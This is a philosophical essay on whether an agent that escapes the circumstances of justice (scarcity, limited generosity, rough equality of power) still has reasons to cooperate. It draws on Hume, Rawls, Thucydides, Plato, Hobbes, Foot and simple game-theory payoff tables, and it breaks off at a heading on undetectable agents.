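# Whether an agent who has escaped the circumstances of justice still has reasons to cooperate

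## What the circumstances of justice are and how an agent can leave them

The circumstances of justice are the conditions under which people need rules about property, promises and fair shares, and can make them work. They are usually listed as moderate scarcity of goods, limited generosity and rough equality of power. Many philosophers hold that rules of justice serve no purpose where these conditions fail, for instance where goods are so plentiful that nobody wants what another has. David Hume gave the classic account of these conditions in *Of the origin of justice and property*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). John Rawls popularized the name in *A Theory of Justice* (1971).

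The circumstances of justice can stop holding for an agent, which may be a person, a company or a state. An agent cooperates when it keeps its agreements and observes mutually beneficial rules, even when it loses something by doing so on that occasion. It cooperates partly because it expects sanctions if it doesn't, meaning any disadvantage others impose for non-cooperation, such as punishment, a bad reputation or a refusal to deal with it again. An escaped agent is one to which at least one of the circumstances no longer applies, so that others can no longer impose sanctions on it. Does it still have reasons to cooperate, and if so, of what kind? The answer depends a good deal on what role each circumstance played before the agent escaped.

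### Hume's conditions

In the *Treatise*, Hume is mostly concerned with property. He distinguishes satisfactions of the mind, advantages of the body, and possessions acquired by work and luck. Other people cannot take the first from us, and they can deprive us of the second but cannot use it themselves. Only possessions can pass from one person to another without losing their value, and there are never enough of them for everyone. Because people are also selfish, or at least generous only within limits, they will quarrel over possessions.

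Scarcity explains why people want what others hold, ease of transfer explains why they can gain by taking it, and limited generosity explains why they do not simply share. Hume thinks generosity is limited because affection is partial, not because people are egoists. In his view, nearly everyone's kind affections, taken together, outweigh their selfish ones, and he points to heads of households who spend most of their fortunes on their wives and children. But such affection does not protect strangers, since a father may rob them out of love to feed his family.

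People resolve this difficulty by a convention under which each leaves the others in possession of their goods, provided that they do the same for him. The convention requires no promises, and Hume compares it to two men who row a boat together without having promised to. A single just act may be a pure loss, as when an honest man restores a fortune to a miser or a seditious bigot, but the whole scheme benefits everyone, since society would collapse without it. But the fact that everyone gains from the scheme does not show that everyone gains from each act of compliance. This matters for the escaped agent because an agent whose breach does the scheme no damage can apparently enjoy its benefits without the burden of complying.

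Hume, in *Of Justice*, section 3 of his later *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), considers what would happen if the conditions did not hold. If nature gave everyone more than the most voracious appetite could want, nobody would think of dividing goods into mine and yours, just as nobody now claims property in air. Property would also have no use if goods were scarce but each person cared for every other as for himself, and close families already come near to this. Hume then considers the opposite extremes. After a shipwreck, or in a starving city under siege, people may seize whatever keeps them alive, regardless of who owned it before. A virtuous man who falls among ruffians may arm himself with any sword or shield within reach. Hume concludes that by making justice useless, "you thereby totally destroy its essence".

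These cases change the situation of a whole group at once. After the shipwreck, the ordinary rules of property lapse for every survivor. But the people around an escaped agent still live under the old conditions, still need the rules and may still be following them. Two other cases in the *Enquiry* are closer to the escaped agent's situation.

### Weak creatures and solitary beings

Hume imagines a species of rational creatures living among humans, so much weaker than us in body and mind that they could not resist us or, however badly provoked, "make us feel the effects of their resentment". He argues that the laws of humanity would bind us to treat them gently, but we would not, properly speaking, be under any restraint of justice towards them, and they could have no property rights against us. They could keep their possessions only with our permission, would have to give us whatever we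 wanted immediately, and would have only our compassion to protect them. Hume calls this relation command and servile obedience rather than society, which "supposes a degree of equality". Because such secure power would never cause us any inconvenience, rules of justice between the two species would be useless.

Hume then looks for real instances of this situation, and says that our relation to animals is plainly one. He says the superiority of Europeans over the peoples he calls "barbarous Indians" tempted Europeans to imagine that the same was true there, and they threw off all restraints of justice and even of humanity. His word "imagine" suggests that he thought they were wrong about the facts. In many nations, he adds, men reduce women to something like slavery and together have the bodily force to keep them there, but women can commonly break up this alliance through social skill and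 charm. This is an odd remedy, because it makes a woman's claim to justice depend on her ability to win it.

Hume's other thought experiment removes people's need for one another. He imagines that each person has every faculty needed to survive and reproduce, and that people have no dealings with each other. He thinks such a solitary being would be as incapable of justice as of conversation. Mutual forbearance would serve no purpose, so it would never guide a reasonable person's conduct. Hume then rebuilds society in stages, and at each stage the rules of justice extend as far as they are useful. When the sexes unite, they form a family, whose rules cover only its members. When several families join into one society, the rules cover that whole society but nobody outside it. When societies begin to deal with one another for mutual convenience, the rules extend further.

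The strong may not treat the weak creatures however they like, because they still owe them gentle usage. In the *Treatise*, Hume also cautions that he does not claim it was allowable to violate others' property in the imaginary state before society, only that there was no property. But gentle usage is much less than justice, because a master who owes only kindness decides for himself what kindness requires and can take back whatever he has given. Whether humane feeling can itself supply reasons to cooperate is a separate question.

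### Rawls's restatement

Rawls defines the circumstances of justice as the normal conditions "under which human cooperation is both possible and necessary". He calls some of these conditions objective. Many people live at the same time in one territory. They have roughly similar physical and mental powers, or at least none of them can dominate the rest, and others can block anyone's plans by joining forces. Resources are scarce enough to make cooperation worthwhile, but not so scarce that joint ventures must fail. The other conditions are subjective, meaning they concern the people themselves. Their needs are similar or complementary, so they can gain by working together, but each has his own plan of life, and they make conflicting claims on the available resources. Their knowledge is incomplete, and anxiety and bias distort their judgment.

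Rawls says that he adds nothing essential to Hume, but he shifts the emphasis from limited generosity to conflicting ends, which need not be selfish. The ideals of saints and heroes can clash as bitterly as any other interests. Only an association of saints who agreed on a single ideal would have no disputes about justice. Rawls says elsewhere that there would be no occasion for justice without the circumstances of justice, just as there would be no occasion for physical courage without threats to life and limb. An agent that escaped those circumstances might still keep its just character, as a brave man stays brave after moving somewhere safe, but that would not show that the agent had a reason to act on it.

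Rawls also denies that the balance of power determines what justice requires. He holds that "to each according to his threat advantage" is not a conception of justice. His example comes from the philosopher R. B. Braithwaite, who in 1955 used game theory to divide playing time between Matthew, a trumpeter, and Luke, a pianist. Matthew would rather both play at once than neither play, while Luke would rather have silence. Matthew therefore has less to lose if they fail to agree, and Braithwaite's method gives him twenty-six evenings to Luke's seventeen. Rawls thinks this division is clearly wrong. In his theory, rough equality of power helps to explain why people need principles, but the content of the principles does not depend on who can intimidate whom. The same principles would apply to an agent that became more powerful than the others, though the list of circumstances does not settle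 whether it would have reason to follow them.

### What the conditions show

Critics of this tradition, including Brian Barry and Martha Nussbaum, object to the condition of equal power. They argue that one purpose of justice is to protect the weak from the strong, so great inequality ought to make justice more pressing. How far the objection applies to Hume depends on what he meant by the condition.

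Annette Baier (1980), in *Hume on Resentment*, points out that the *Treatise* had no condition of equality. Hume added it in the *Enquiry*, where it means equality in the ability to make others feel the effects of one's resentment. The weak creatures are rational, so they can obey, surrender goods and resent their position, but they cannot make the strong feel the effects of that resentment. Baier thinks that Hume had the relations of men and women in mind. The *Treatise* had described social conventions that laid extra duties of chastity and modesty on women, which naturally raised the question of whether women were really parties to those conventions. She also notes that people can be protected by rules they had no part in making, as children are. On her charitable reading, then, Hume means only that the powerless cannot depend on the conventions of the powerful to cover them. This conclusion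 is considerably weaker, since it allows that the strong might adopt rules that protect the weak, although nothing in the circumstances of justice would force them to.

Where Baier appeals to resentment, Cruise (2020) argues in *The Elements of a Humean Theory of Justice* that the condition is interdependence. Hume establishes each of his other conditions by showing that justice has no application at either extreme, and Cruise looks for the same pattern here. At one extreme, the solitary beings are wholly independent of one another. At the other is complete dependence, where only one side could gain from dealing with the other, and this is how Cruise understands the weak creatures. He adds that brute strength cannot be the measure, since many animals are stronger than human beings and Hume still places them outside society. Cruise also reports a problem with resentment, which he traces to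 Thomas Reid. To resent something is to feel unjustly harmed by someone, so a condition stated in terms of resentment seems to presuppose the justice it is supposed to explain.

The circularity can perhaps be avoided by speaking of a power to hurt others, for which plain anger is enough. Cruise's reading of the weak creatures is harder to reconcile with the text. Their masters receive servile obedience and take whatever they covet, so the masters gain from the relationship, but they have no need to offer terms. It seems better to treat the two thought experiments as making separate points. The weak creatures show what happens when one side cannot hurt the other, and the solitary beings show what happens when neither side needs the other. An agent can be in one of these positions without being in the other.

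In *The Circumstances of Justice*, Simon Hope (2010) rejects a more basic assumption in Barry's and Nussbaum's criticisms, that Hume built mutual advantage into the circumstances. Mutual advantage theory holds that the rules of justice are those that each party does better by accepting, given what each could get without agreement. Hope treats the circumstances as features of the world that no plausible theory of justice can idealize away. If he is right, one can accept the entire list and still deny that people have reason to be just only while it benefits them. Hume's texts give both sides some support. In the *Enquiry* he makes public utility the sole origin of justice, and what is useful to the public may be bad for the agent. In the *Treatise* he says that people first submit to the rules out of self-interest.

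### The one-shot prisoner's dilemma

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, shows more precisely why cooperation needs support. In one example, two farmers who will never meet again must each decide tonight, without knowing the other's choice, whether to spend tomorrow helping in the other's field. A farmer gains 3 by receiving help and loses 1 by giving it. In each cell of the table, the first number is farmer A's total and the second is farmer B's.

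| | B helps | B stays at home |
|---|---|---|
| **A helps** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **A stays at home** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

If B helps, A gets 3 by staying at home and 2 by helping. If B stays at home, A gets 0 by staying at home and −1 by helping. Whatever B does, A gets 1 more by staying at home, and the same holds for B. So both stay at home and get 0, although each would have got 2 if both had helped. This is a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, named after a story about two prisoners who must each decide whether to confess. "One-shot" means the parties play only once, so neither can reward or punish the other later.

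The farmers' case has scarcity, limited generosity and equal power, yet a rule of mutual help would not survive there. In *The Circumstances of Justice*, Peter Vanderschraaf (2018) argues that the standard list is inadequate because the prisoner's dilemma and Thomas Hobbes's state of nature, in which people live without government, both satisfy it even though justice is impossible in them. On his account, parties are in the circumstances of justice when their situation allows several optimal conventions, which they can reach if all of them contribute to a cooperative surplus, and when anyone who contributes risks being let down by others who do not. He thinks this account is closer to Hume's view than the list usually attributed to Hume.

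A convention in this sense is, roughly, a pattern of conduct that each party does best to follow so long as the others follow it. Mutual help in the table is not such a pattern, since either farmer gains by dropping out, but sanctions can turn it into one. Suppose the village imposes a fine of 2 on anyone who stays at home. A then does better by helping whatever B does. If B helps, A gets 2 by helping and 1 by staying at home, and if B stays at home, A loses 1 by helping and 2 by staying at home. Any fine larger than the cost of helping has this effect. An escaped agent no longer faces the fine, but its neighbours do, so they go on helping and the agent can get 3 by staying at home, where it used to get 2 by helping.

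### Reasons, decisive reasons and motives

It doesn't follow from these numbers that the agent has no reason to help. A reason to do something is a consideration that counts in favour of doing it. A decisive reason outweighs whatever counts against doing it, so the agent ought, all things considered, to act on it. Someone who has promised to drive a friend to the station has a reason to go. If her child falls ill that evening, she may have a stronger reason to stay, but the promise is still a reason to go, which is why she calls to apologize. Having a reason also differs from being motivated, since she might have decisive reason to go and not feel moved to.

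Geoffrey Sayre-McCord (2014) explains in *Hume on the Artificial Virtues* that Hume ties every duty to a motive that occurs in human nature, but a particular person can have the duty while lacking the motive. Such a person may hate himself for lacking it and do the act from a sense of duty. Hume also distinguishes the natural obligation to justice, which is interest, from the moral obligation, which is the sentiment of right and wrong. Injustice that is too distant to affect us still displeases us, because we sympathize with those who suffer from it. An agent might therefore lose its natural obligation and still be blamed for injustice. Hume adds that this sympathy is too weak to control our passions, so the blame may not change what the agent does.

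The payoffs in the table count only labour spent and help received. They reflect only some of the agent's prudential reasons (those based on the agent's own interests), since an uneasy conscience might also make the agent worse off. Removing the fine removes one prudential reason to cooperate. The table doesn't show whether other reasons remain or whether any of them is decisive.

### Four ways of leaving

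Concealment is the most familiar way to leave the circumstances of justice. A bookkeeper finds that she can move money from a charity's account into her own without leaving any trace. She is no stronger than her colleagues and needs them as much as ever, but until they find her out, they cannot make her feel their resentment, because they do not know whom to resent. Rawls counts incomplete knowledge among the circumstances of justice. Concealment is an extreme form of this condition, and it prevents others from holding her to account. The classic example is Plato's ring of Gyges, which makes its wearer invisible.

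An agent can also leave the circumstances of justice by having superior power, which requires no secrecy. An armed expedition that lands near an unarmed village can carry off the grain in daylight, because the villagers can do nothing about it even though they know who did it. Rough equality, the condition that no one can dominate the rest, no longer holds. In terms of the farmers' example, the village cannot collect its fine, and the stronger party can also force the villagers to help, so it gets 3 whatever they would have chosen.

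Self-sufficiency works differently, because it removes the need for what others could offer. Suppose a woman on a remote plot grows all her own food and wants neither trade nor company. Help that is worth 3 to her neighbour is worth nothing to her. Mutual help would now leave her at −1, which is worse than no dealings at all, so she is no longer in a prisoner's dilemma. For her, scarcity and interdependence have both ended, and her neighbours cannot punish her by refusing to deal with her. She may be frail, however, and if her neighbours could burn down her house, she still has a prudential reason not to provoke them. To that extent, she has not escaped the circumstances of justice. A slave-owner is in the reverse position, because he has overwhelming power over people whose labour he needs.

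An agent may also have already received its side of a bargain. Cruise retells Hume's case of two farmers whose crops ripen a week apart. The farmer with the early crop gets help and brings in his harvest. The next week, he must decide whether to help his neighbour, though he can expect nothing more from the exchange. On the earlier figures, he holds 3 if he stays at home and 2 if he goes. The only change in his position is that he no longer depends on what his neighbour will do under this bargain. He is no stronger, richer or harder to see, and he will need help again next year. If the rest of the village hears of the breach and will not work with him afterwards, he has not escaped. To escape, he also needs something like a breach that nobody can prove, or a plan to sell up and leave before the next harvest.

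## The argument that an agent who needs nobody has no reason to cooperate

The simplest view is that an agent that has escaped the circumstances of justice has no reason left to cooperate. On this view, people cooperate because they need or fear one another, so an agent that neither needs nor fears anyone can do as it likes. Thucydides, Plato and Thomas Hobbes all set out versions of this argument, although Thucydides and Plato presented it through other speakers and Hobbes applied it mainly to God.

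### The Athenians at Melos

In 416 BC, during the war between Athens and Sparta, the Athenians landed about three thousand heavy infantry on the small island of Melos. The Melians were Spartan colonists who had stayed neutral until Athens plundered their land. Before attacking, the Athenian generals sent envoys to negotiate. Thucydides presents the negotiation as a dialogue in his *History of the Peloponnesian War*.

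The Athenian envoys refuse to discuss justice. They will not claim a right to their empire, and they do not want to hear that Melos has done Athens no wrong. They say that questions of right arise only when neither side can overpower the other, and that otherwise "the strong do what they can and the weak suffer what they must". The Melians therefore have to appeal to Athens's interests. They say that Athens should preserve the practice of letting anyone in danger appeal to what is fair, because Athens would need that protection itself if its empire fell and it faced terrible vengeance. They also warn that an attack on one neutral city will turn the others into enemies. The envoys accept the first risk and consider the second minor.

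The envoys also refuse the Melians' offer to stay neutral and friendly, explaining that Athens' subjects would take friendship with Melos as a sign of weakness and Melian hatred as evidence of Athenian power. This reply suggests that Athens had not really escaped the circumstances of justice. It could treat Melos as it liked, but it feared its own subjects, and on the envoys' account that fear was a large part of the reason for the attack. Without it, Athens could have left Melos alone. The Melians held out until the winter and then surrendered. The Athenians killed the men, sold the women and children as slaves, and later sent five hundred settlers to the island, but they lost the war twelve years after the expedition.

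The envoys' famous sentence is also mostly about how states behave. They believe that gods and men, by a necessary law of their nature, rule wherever they can, and that the Melians would do the same if they had the same power. If that is true, the Melians might be hypocrites to complain, but the strong could still have reasons to hold back. The envoys mention one themselves when they say that states do best if they stand up to their equals, defer to their superiors and treat their inferiors with moderation.

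### Glaucon's compact

In the second book of Plato's *Republic*, Glaucon gives an account of justice that he does not believe but wants Socrates to refute. On this account, doing wrong is good for the wrongdoer and suffering wrong is bad, but the harm of suffering it exceeds the gain from doing it. People who have tried both, and who cannot do wrong without also suffering it, agree to give up both. They turn their agreements into laws and call whatever the laws require just. Justice is therefore a compromise between the best position, which is to do wrong and get away with it, and the worst, which is to suffer wrong with no means of retaliating. Anyone strong enough to hold the best position would never make the agreement, because "he'd be crazy to do any such thing" (translation used in Horky, 2021, *Law and Justice among the Socratics*).

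In *The Invisible Foole*, Vanderschraaf (2009) turns Glaucon's story into a game with three strategies. An unjust player tries to exploit the others. A just player cooperates with anyone who is not unjust and retaliates against anyone who is. A victim makes himself helpless. The table ranks one player's outcomes from 1 (best) to 5 (worst), depending on what everyone else does.

| | Others are victims | Others are just | Others are unjust |
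|---|---|---|---|
| **Player is a victim** | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| **Player is just** | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| **Player is unjust** | 1 | 4 | 4 |

If the others are just, the player does best by being just too, since they would retaliate against injustice and he would drop from his second-best outcome to his fourth. Universal justice is therefore an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by changing strategy alone. Universal injustice is also an equilibrium, but Vanderschraaf considers it fragile, because a player surrounded by unjust people loses nothing by switching to justice, and after he switches, the others do best by being just to him.

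Escape moves the player from the middle column to the left one. His neighbours may still treat each other justly and be willing to punish wrongdoers, but they cannot punish him, so they are in effect victims. Acting unjustly now gives him his best outcome, and acting justly gives him only his third-best. He probably gains more than the table shows, since the victims in Vanderschraaf's game are passive, whereas an escaped agent's neighbours may still be working for his benefit.

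Glaucon's strong man refuses to make the agreement, which is different from breaking it. He is like someone who lives on a hill and would be foolish to buy flood insurance. But most escaped agents were once as weak as everybody else and accepted the rules while they needed them. They may still owe something for that protection, just as a man who bought flood insurance in the valley and then moved uphill may still owe the company for the months when it covered him.

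An unknown Greek writer of about 400 BC, whom scholars call Anonymus Iamblichi, considered a similar strong man. In the passage that Horky translates, the writer imagines a man whom no weapon can wound and no disease can touch, and argues that even he could not safely live by greed and ignore the law. Everyone else would unite against him and overcome him by skill or by force, so he could be safe only by using his strength to support law and justice. But if the crowd can overcome him, he was never invulnerable, and the writer has changed the example instead of answering it. The argument works better against people who merely believe they are invulnerable, as many tyrants have.

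### Hobbes on irresistible power

In *De Cive* (1642), Hobbes imagines a man so powerful that everyone else together could not resist him. Hobbes thinks that everyone has by nature a right to everything, including a right to rule everyone else. This right is only a liberty, meaning that whoever has it does no wrong by using it, but other people have no duty to let him succeed. People gave the right up because they were roughly equal in strength and would have destroyed one another in a war if they had all kept it. The irresistible man has nothing to fear from such a war, so he would have had "no cause why he should part with that Right".

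The same man appears in *Of the Kingdome of God by Nature*, a chapter of *Leviathan* (1651), where Hobbes writes that he would have had no reason not to rule and defend both himself and the others at his own discretion. In both books, Hobbes uses the man to explain how God can have a right to afflict people who have done nothing wrong, as he afflicted Job. Hobbes argues that God has this right simply because nobody can resist him.

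Hobbes derives the duty to obey God from human weakness, since a person who has no hope of resisting can only yield. In a note to *De Cive*, he asks doubtful readers to imagine two omnipotent beings and consider which would be bound to obey the other. He expects them to answer that neither would. That seems right, but cooperation does not require the obedience that subjects owe a ruler. Two omnipotent beings who had made an agreement might still each have reason to keep it.

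It also matters that Hobbes's irresistible man never gave up his right. In *Leviathan*, Hobbes defines injustice as breaking a covenant, a binding agreement, so nobody can be unjust before making one. A man who has always been irresistible and has made no covenants therefore cannot be unjust. Hobbes explains why this man would keep his right, but not why an agent that surrendered the same right by making covenants while it was weak would get it back by becoming irresistible.

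Hobbes thought that no human being had irresistible power. In the chapter of *Leviathan* on covenants, he argues that in the state of war nobody can hope to defend himself by his own strength or wit without confederates. He uses this claim to answer the Foole, an imaginary opponent who thinks it reasonable to break a covenant whenever doing so pays. Hobbes adds that even if people were unequal by nature, they would have to treat one another as equals, because people who think themselves equal will make peace only on equal terms. Anyone who needs peace therefore has a good reason to treat others as equals.

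### The argument in three steps

The argument common to these texts has two premises and a conclusion.

1. An agent has reason to cooperate only if it needs the cooperation of others or has reason to fear their sanctions.
2. An escaped agent neither needs their cooperation nor has reason to fear their sanctions.
3. Therefore, an escaped agent has no reason to cooperate.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but the word "need" is ambiguous. The undetectable bookkeeper, the farmer who has already had his help and the slave-owner all still need other people, so the second premise, read loosely, is false of all three. But if they have really escaped the circumstances of justice, they can get what they need without cooperating. The premises should therefore be about needs that an agent can satisfy only by doing its own part.

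The argument also depends on the words "only if". Nearly everyone agrees that need and fear give people reasons to cooperate, but it does not follow that people have no such reasons without them. Suppose a man visits his mother every Sunday because he is afraid she will disinherit him, and then he learns that she has spent all her money. He has lost one reason to visit, but he may have had others all along. The conclusion requires the much stronger claim that nothing except need or fear ever gives an agent reason to cooperate.

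The first premise is easily confused with the weaker claim that people in general need rules of property and promising. People would probably not have invented these rules otherwise, and Glaucon's story about the compact is partly about how they began. The weaker claim is plausible, but it does not support the conclusion, because a rule can begin in a common need and still give reasons to someone who does not share that need. For example, a town may set up a fire brigade because most of its houses are made of wood, and the owner of the one stone house may still have reason to pay his share. The conclusion does follow if the premise means that each agent must itself need to comply, but then a defender of the argument has to explain why anyone should accept the premise.

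Many Greek writers would have accepted something close to this argument. *Just Prospering?* (Anderson 2024) describes how they argued for generations over whether justice makes the just person's life better or worse. Anderson says that many ancient authors would have taken proof that it made that life worse as sufficient reason to reject its demands. Most philosophers today assume that morality often requires sacrifice and do not think this gives anyone less reason to be moral. Some conclude that the Greeks were not really doing moral philosophy, a complaint H. A. Prichard made in 1912.

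Even the Greek assumption does not entail the first premise. Someone can believe justice must benefit the just person without believing it must do so by winning help or preventing punishment. Socrates, for instance, replies to Glaucon that injustice corrupts the soul of the person who commits it. If he is right, even someone nobody can punish has a prudential reason to be just.

### No reason, an outweighed reason and no need

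People who accept the argument often state its conclusion as the claim that an escaped agent does not need to cooperate, which may mean several things. Suppose a woman on the last day of a foreign holiday has an umbrella she borrowed from a café. She will never come back, and the owner does not know her name. One might say that she has no reason to return it, or that she has a reason, since the owner lent it to her in good faith, but the long walk back through the rain is a stronger reason not to. One might also say that she has a reason to return it but does not need to act on it.

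Showing that the agent has no reason at all to cooperate requires ruling out every possible source of reasons other than her own needs and fears. The café owner's good faith is an obvious source, and the argument excludes it only by assuming the first premise.

The claim that her reason is outweighed does not require such a sweeping premise, but it cannot be true of escaped agents in general, because it depends on how much of a burden cooperation is in each case. In the example of the two farmers, staying at home was worth 1 more than helping, so any reason to help that remains after the farmer escapes must be worth more than 1 to be decisive. But if he becomes so rich that an afternoon's work is only a tenth of the burden it was, a reason one tenth as strong is enough. Great power often makes cooperation easy. An agent that has escaped by becoming very strong may therefore have less reason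 not to cooperate than a poor man has not to return a purse he finds in the road.

The claim that she does not need to return the umbrella is true if it means that she can get everything she wants without returning it. But people often have decisive reason to do things that serve no need of their own, such as telling a stranger that he has dropped his passport. The speaker may instead mean that her reason makes returning the umbrella nice but not required. He then has to explain why it would have been required if the owner had known her name.

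The classic texts do not all support the same conclusion. When Glaucon says that the strong man would be crazy to make the agreement, he is judging the balance of reasons, and the man could be crazy to make it even if he had some reason to. When Glaucon says that people accept justice only because they are too weak to do wrong, he comes closer to saying that the strong have no reason to be just. Hobbes says that the irresistible man has no reason to give up his liberty, but having a liberty to do something is different from having a reason to do it. The man could keep his liberty and still leave his neighbours in peace, and Hobbes imagines him defending them.

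### Three kinds of conditional reason

A defender of the argument might point out that reasons to cooperate are conditional. Nobody has to keep the rules whatever happens, and anyone who keeps them among cheats can lose everything he has. It may therefore seem natural that the reasons disappear when circumstances change. But reasons can depend on different conditions, and escape does not affect all of those conditions in the same way. Suppose a farmer has become so rich and well guarded that his village can do nothing to him. His neighbours still come to help with his harvest, out of habit or decency. Does he have reason to help with theirs?

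Some reasons exist only while a condition holds. A lodger has reason to follow the rules of the house only as long as he lives there. If the farmer had reason to help only while the village could hurt him, that reason is gone. Hobbes's account of obedience to God has this form, with human weakness as the condition. But if the condition was that the neighbours were helping him, or that he was accepting their help, it still holds and he still has reason to help. These conditions are usually hard to tell apart, because most villagers both receive help and can suffer if they refuse to give it. The farmer's wealth separates them, since he still receives help but can no longer be hurt for refusing to give it.

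Other reasons are standing reasons whose content is conditional. A driver always has reason to stop if the light is red. She still has this reason when the light is green, but she can satisfy it by driving on. The farmer may have a standing reason to cooperate if others do. Since the others are cooperating, he now has reason to help them. His guards make no difference, because the condition is about what the neighbours do, not what they could do to him.

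A reason may also have a need as its ground. The ground of a reason is the fact that counts in favour of the action, while a condition is something that has to be true for the ground to count. If a man has reason to drink because he is thirsty, his thirst is the ground, and the water's being clean is a condition. Perhaps the farmer's only reason to help his neighbour was that he would otherwise have had nobody to bring in his own crop. If he can now hire or compel all the labour he wants, that reason has lapsed, just as a patient's reason to take medicine lapses when he recovers. But if the ground was his neighbour's need, the farmer's becoming rich has not removed it.

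The appeal to conditional reasons therefore gives the argument less support than it seems to. Nearly everyone accepts that people may stop cooperating with those who cheat them. That makes cooperation conditional on how others behave, and the farmer's neighbours meet the condition. To conclude that he has no reason to help, one has to add that his reason was grounded in his own need, which restates the first premise.

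The defender can reply by asking why anyone has a standing reason to cooperate when others do. Repeating that the farmer's neighbours are cooperating does not answer this, because the farmer wants to know why their cooperation should matter to him. If the only possible answer is that everyone needs the others to continue, then the standing reason depends on that need, and an agent who needs nobody does not have it.

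### Hobbes on conscience and action

Hobbes's laws of nature, the rules that he thinks reason gives us for securing peace, raise this difficulty especially clearly. In the chapter of *Leviathan* called "Of Other Laws of Nature", he says that the laws always bind in conscience, which means that we must want them to take effect and make a sincere and constant effort towards that end. But they do not always bind in action, so we do not always have to do what they prescribe. A modest man who kept all his promises where nobody else did would "make himself a prey to others", and rules meant to preserve people's lives cannot require that of him. But a man who has sufficient security that others will observe the laws towards him, and still does not observe them, is seeking war.

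Vanderschraaf, following Gregory Kavka, reads each of Hobbes's laws as a main clause that states a requirement and a further clause that allows people to break it when they expect others to do so and want to avoid exploitation. Breaking an agreement for that reason is a defensive violation, while breaking it with someone who is keeping it is an offensive violation, which no clause allows. The rich farmer commits an offensive violation if he lets his neighbours bring in his harvest and then stays at home instead of helping with theirs.

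He cannot escape his obligations by insulting his neighbours until they stop helping him. That might work if his reason to cooperate were only "help if they help". But Hobbes's laws also bind in conscience, so they require him to want the arrangement to succeed. Driving his neighbours away to be rid of his obligations therefore breaks the laws, even if he does it before the harvest begins.

On this account, the laws appear to bind an irresistible agent more tightly than they bind anyone else. Weak people can often use the excuse Hobbes allows, that it was too dangerous to go first, but an irresistible agent never can. In *De Cive*, Hobbes considers a man whom no human power could resist and from whom his subjects could not hide their malice. He says that they would not need to swear oaths to such a man, because he could punish them himself if they broke their word. The man therefore has better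 security for other people's promises than any ordinary person could have.

However, although this man meets the condition in Hobbes's rule that a person with security ought to comply, Hobbes's reason for the rule does not apply to him. Hobbes says that whoever refuses a safe peace is seeking war and, with it, his own violent destruction, but an irresistible man has no violence to fear. The chapter on God's kingdom ends with a list of natural punishments, in which intemperance leads to disease, injustice to the violence of enemies, and negligent government to rebellion. The irresistible man might still ruin his health, but enemies and rebels could not harm him. Hobbes's only remaining reply is that God also commands the laws of nature, and a man whom no human power could resist would still be weaker than God. This reply gives the man something to fear again, so it leaves the first premise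 unchanged.

### Foot on rules and reasons

The irresistible man now falls under a rule that he may have no reason to follow. Philippa Foot, in *Morality as a System of Hypothetical Imperatives* (1972), argues that this is coherent. Her title refers to Immanuel Kant's distinction between hypothetical imperatives, which state what a person should do to get something he wants, and categorical imperatives, which apply whatever he wants. Philosophers usually take moral judgments to be categorical, and Foot agrees that we use the word "should" in two ways. If we tell a traveller that he should take a certain train because we think he is going home, we withdraw the advice when we learn that he is going somewhere else, but we do not withdraw a moral judgment when we learn that the action would do nothing for the agent's interests or desires.

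Rules of etiquette and club rules, like moral judgments, apply even to people who don't care about following them. Foot imagines a club secretary who tells a member that he should not bring ladies into the smoking room. The member is resigning tomorrow and doesn't care about his reputation in the club. The secretary does not take the statement back, because the rule applies to the member until he leaves. The member is a small-scale case of the escaped agent. He can admit that he is breaking the rule and still ask why he should follow it, and Foot thinks he might be right to say he has no reason to.

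She thinks people can ask the same question about morality. Philosophers say moral requirements are inescapable or have binding force, but she suspects these phrases may only express the feelings that strict moral teaching has produced in us. She compares this to a person feeling that he is falling when he is not moving downwards. On her view, someone who rejects morality because he sees no reason to obey it is guilty of "villainy but not of inconsistency". He need not be irrational either, because irrational people defeat their own purposes and he may be achieving all of his.

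If Foot is right, it is no use merely telling an escaped agent that "cooperate if others do" still applies to it. But she thinks people can have reasons that don't rest on self-interest, let alone on need or fear. Her hypothetical imperatives include what a person should do because it is in his interest and also what he should do because he wants something, and people want many things besides their own advantage. They are devoted to their families, countries and causes. A man may love truth and liberty and want everyone to receive a certain minimum of respect. Even where an honest act seems to do no good, he may have reason to be honest because he wants to live openly and in good faith with his neighbours. In a footnote, Foot withdraws her earlier claim that virtue has to benefit the virtuous person.

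Such a man would still have his reasons after his escape, because he was not cooperating out of need or fear. Two agents could therefore be equally strong and equally safe, and yet only one of them might have reason to cooperate. The first premise would be false of some agents and perhaps true of others. Many readers have found this hard to accept, because it means that someone who cares about nobody may correctly say that he has no reason to be just. Foot accepts this consequence in the article, though she later gave up the view. She thinks that devotion can support morality more firmly than one might expect, and mentions the citizens of Leningrad, who withstood a siege in the Second World War through their shared loyalty to the city. But the people of Leningrad also shared a danger, whereas the neighbours of an escaped agent would have to rely on the loyalty of someone who was in none.

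### Where the main replies attack

Many people reply that the agent hasn't escaped the circumstances of justice. The Melians replied this way when they warned Athens about its future, as did Hobbes when he told the Foole that everyone needs confederates. Others say that a secret wrongdoer can never be sure of staying hidden, or that even a very powerful agent gets more from willing partners than from frightened ones. These are all objections to the second premise. How well they work depends on the agent's situation, and they don't settle whether an agent that needs nothing and has nothing to fear would have reason to cooperate.

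Plato grants that the agent is safe but attacks the first premise. He argues that being unjust is itself bad for the unjust person, so need and fear are not the only prudential reasons for cooperating. Philosophers who appeal to the claims of other people also attack this premise, but they go further and deny that the reason has to be prudential at all. Some say that a person who accepts the benefits of a common scheme owes the others his fair share of the work. This would also explain why the rich farmer has a standing reason to cooperate with neighbours who are still cooperating with him.

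Other philosophers accept that reasons to cooperate begin in an agent's needs but deny that the need must still exist when the agent acts. Suppose an agent could win the trust of others only by becoming the kind of agent that keeps its agreements, and it had good reason to become one at the time. They argue that it still has reason to keep an agreement after it has nothing more to gain by it. They reject the first premise because it makes an agent's reasons depend entirely on its needs and fears when it acts.

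## Agents who cannot be detected

An undetectable agent escapes sanctions through concealment alone. Philosophers usually discuss this agent alongside three characters who doubt that they always have reason to be just: Hobbes's Foole, Plato's shepherd and Hume's sensible knave. The three differ in what they can get away with, and a reply that works against one may fail against another.

### The Foole, the shepherd and the knave

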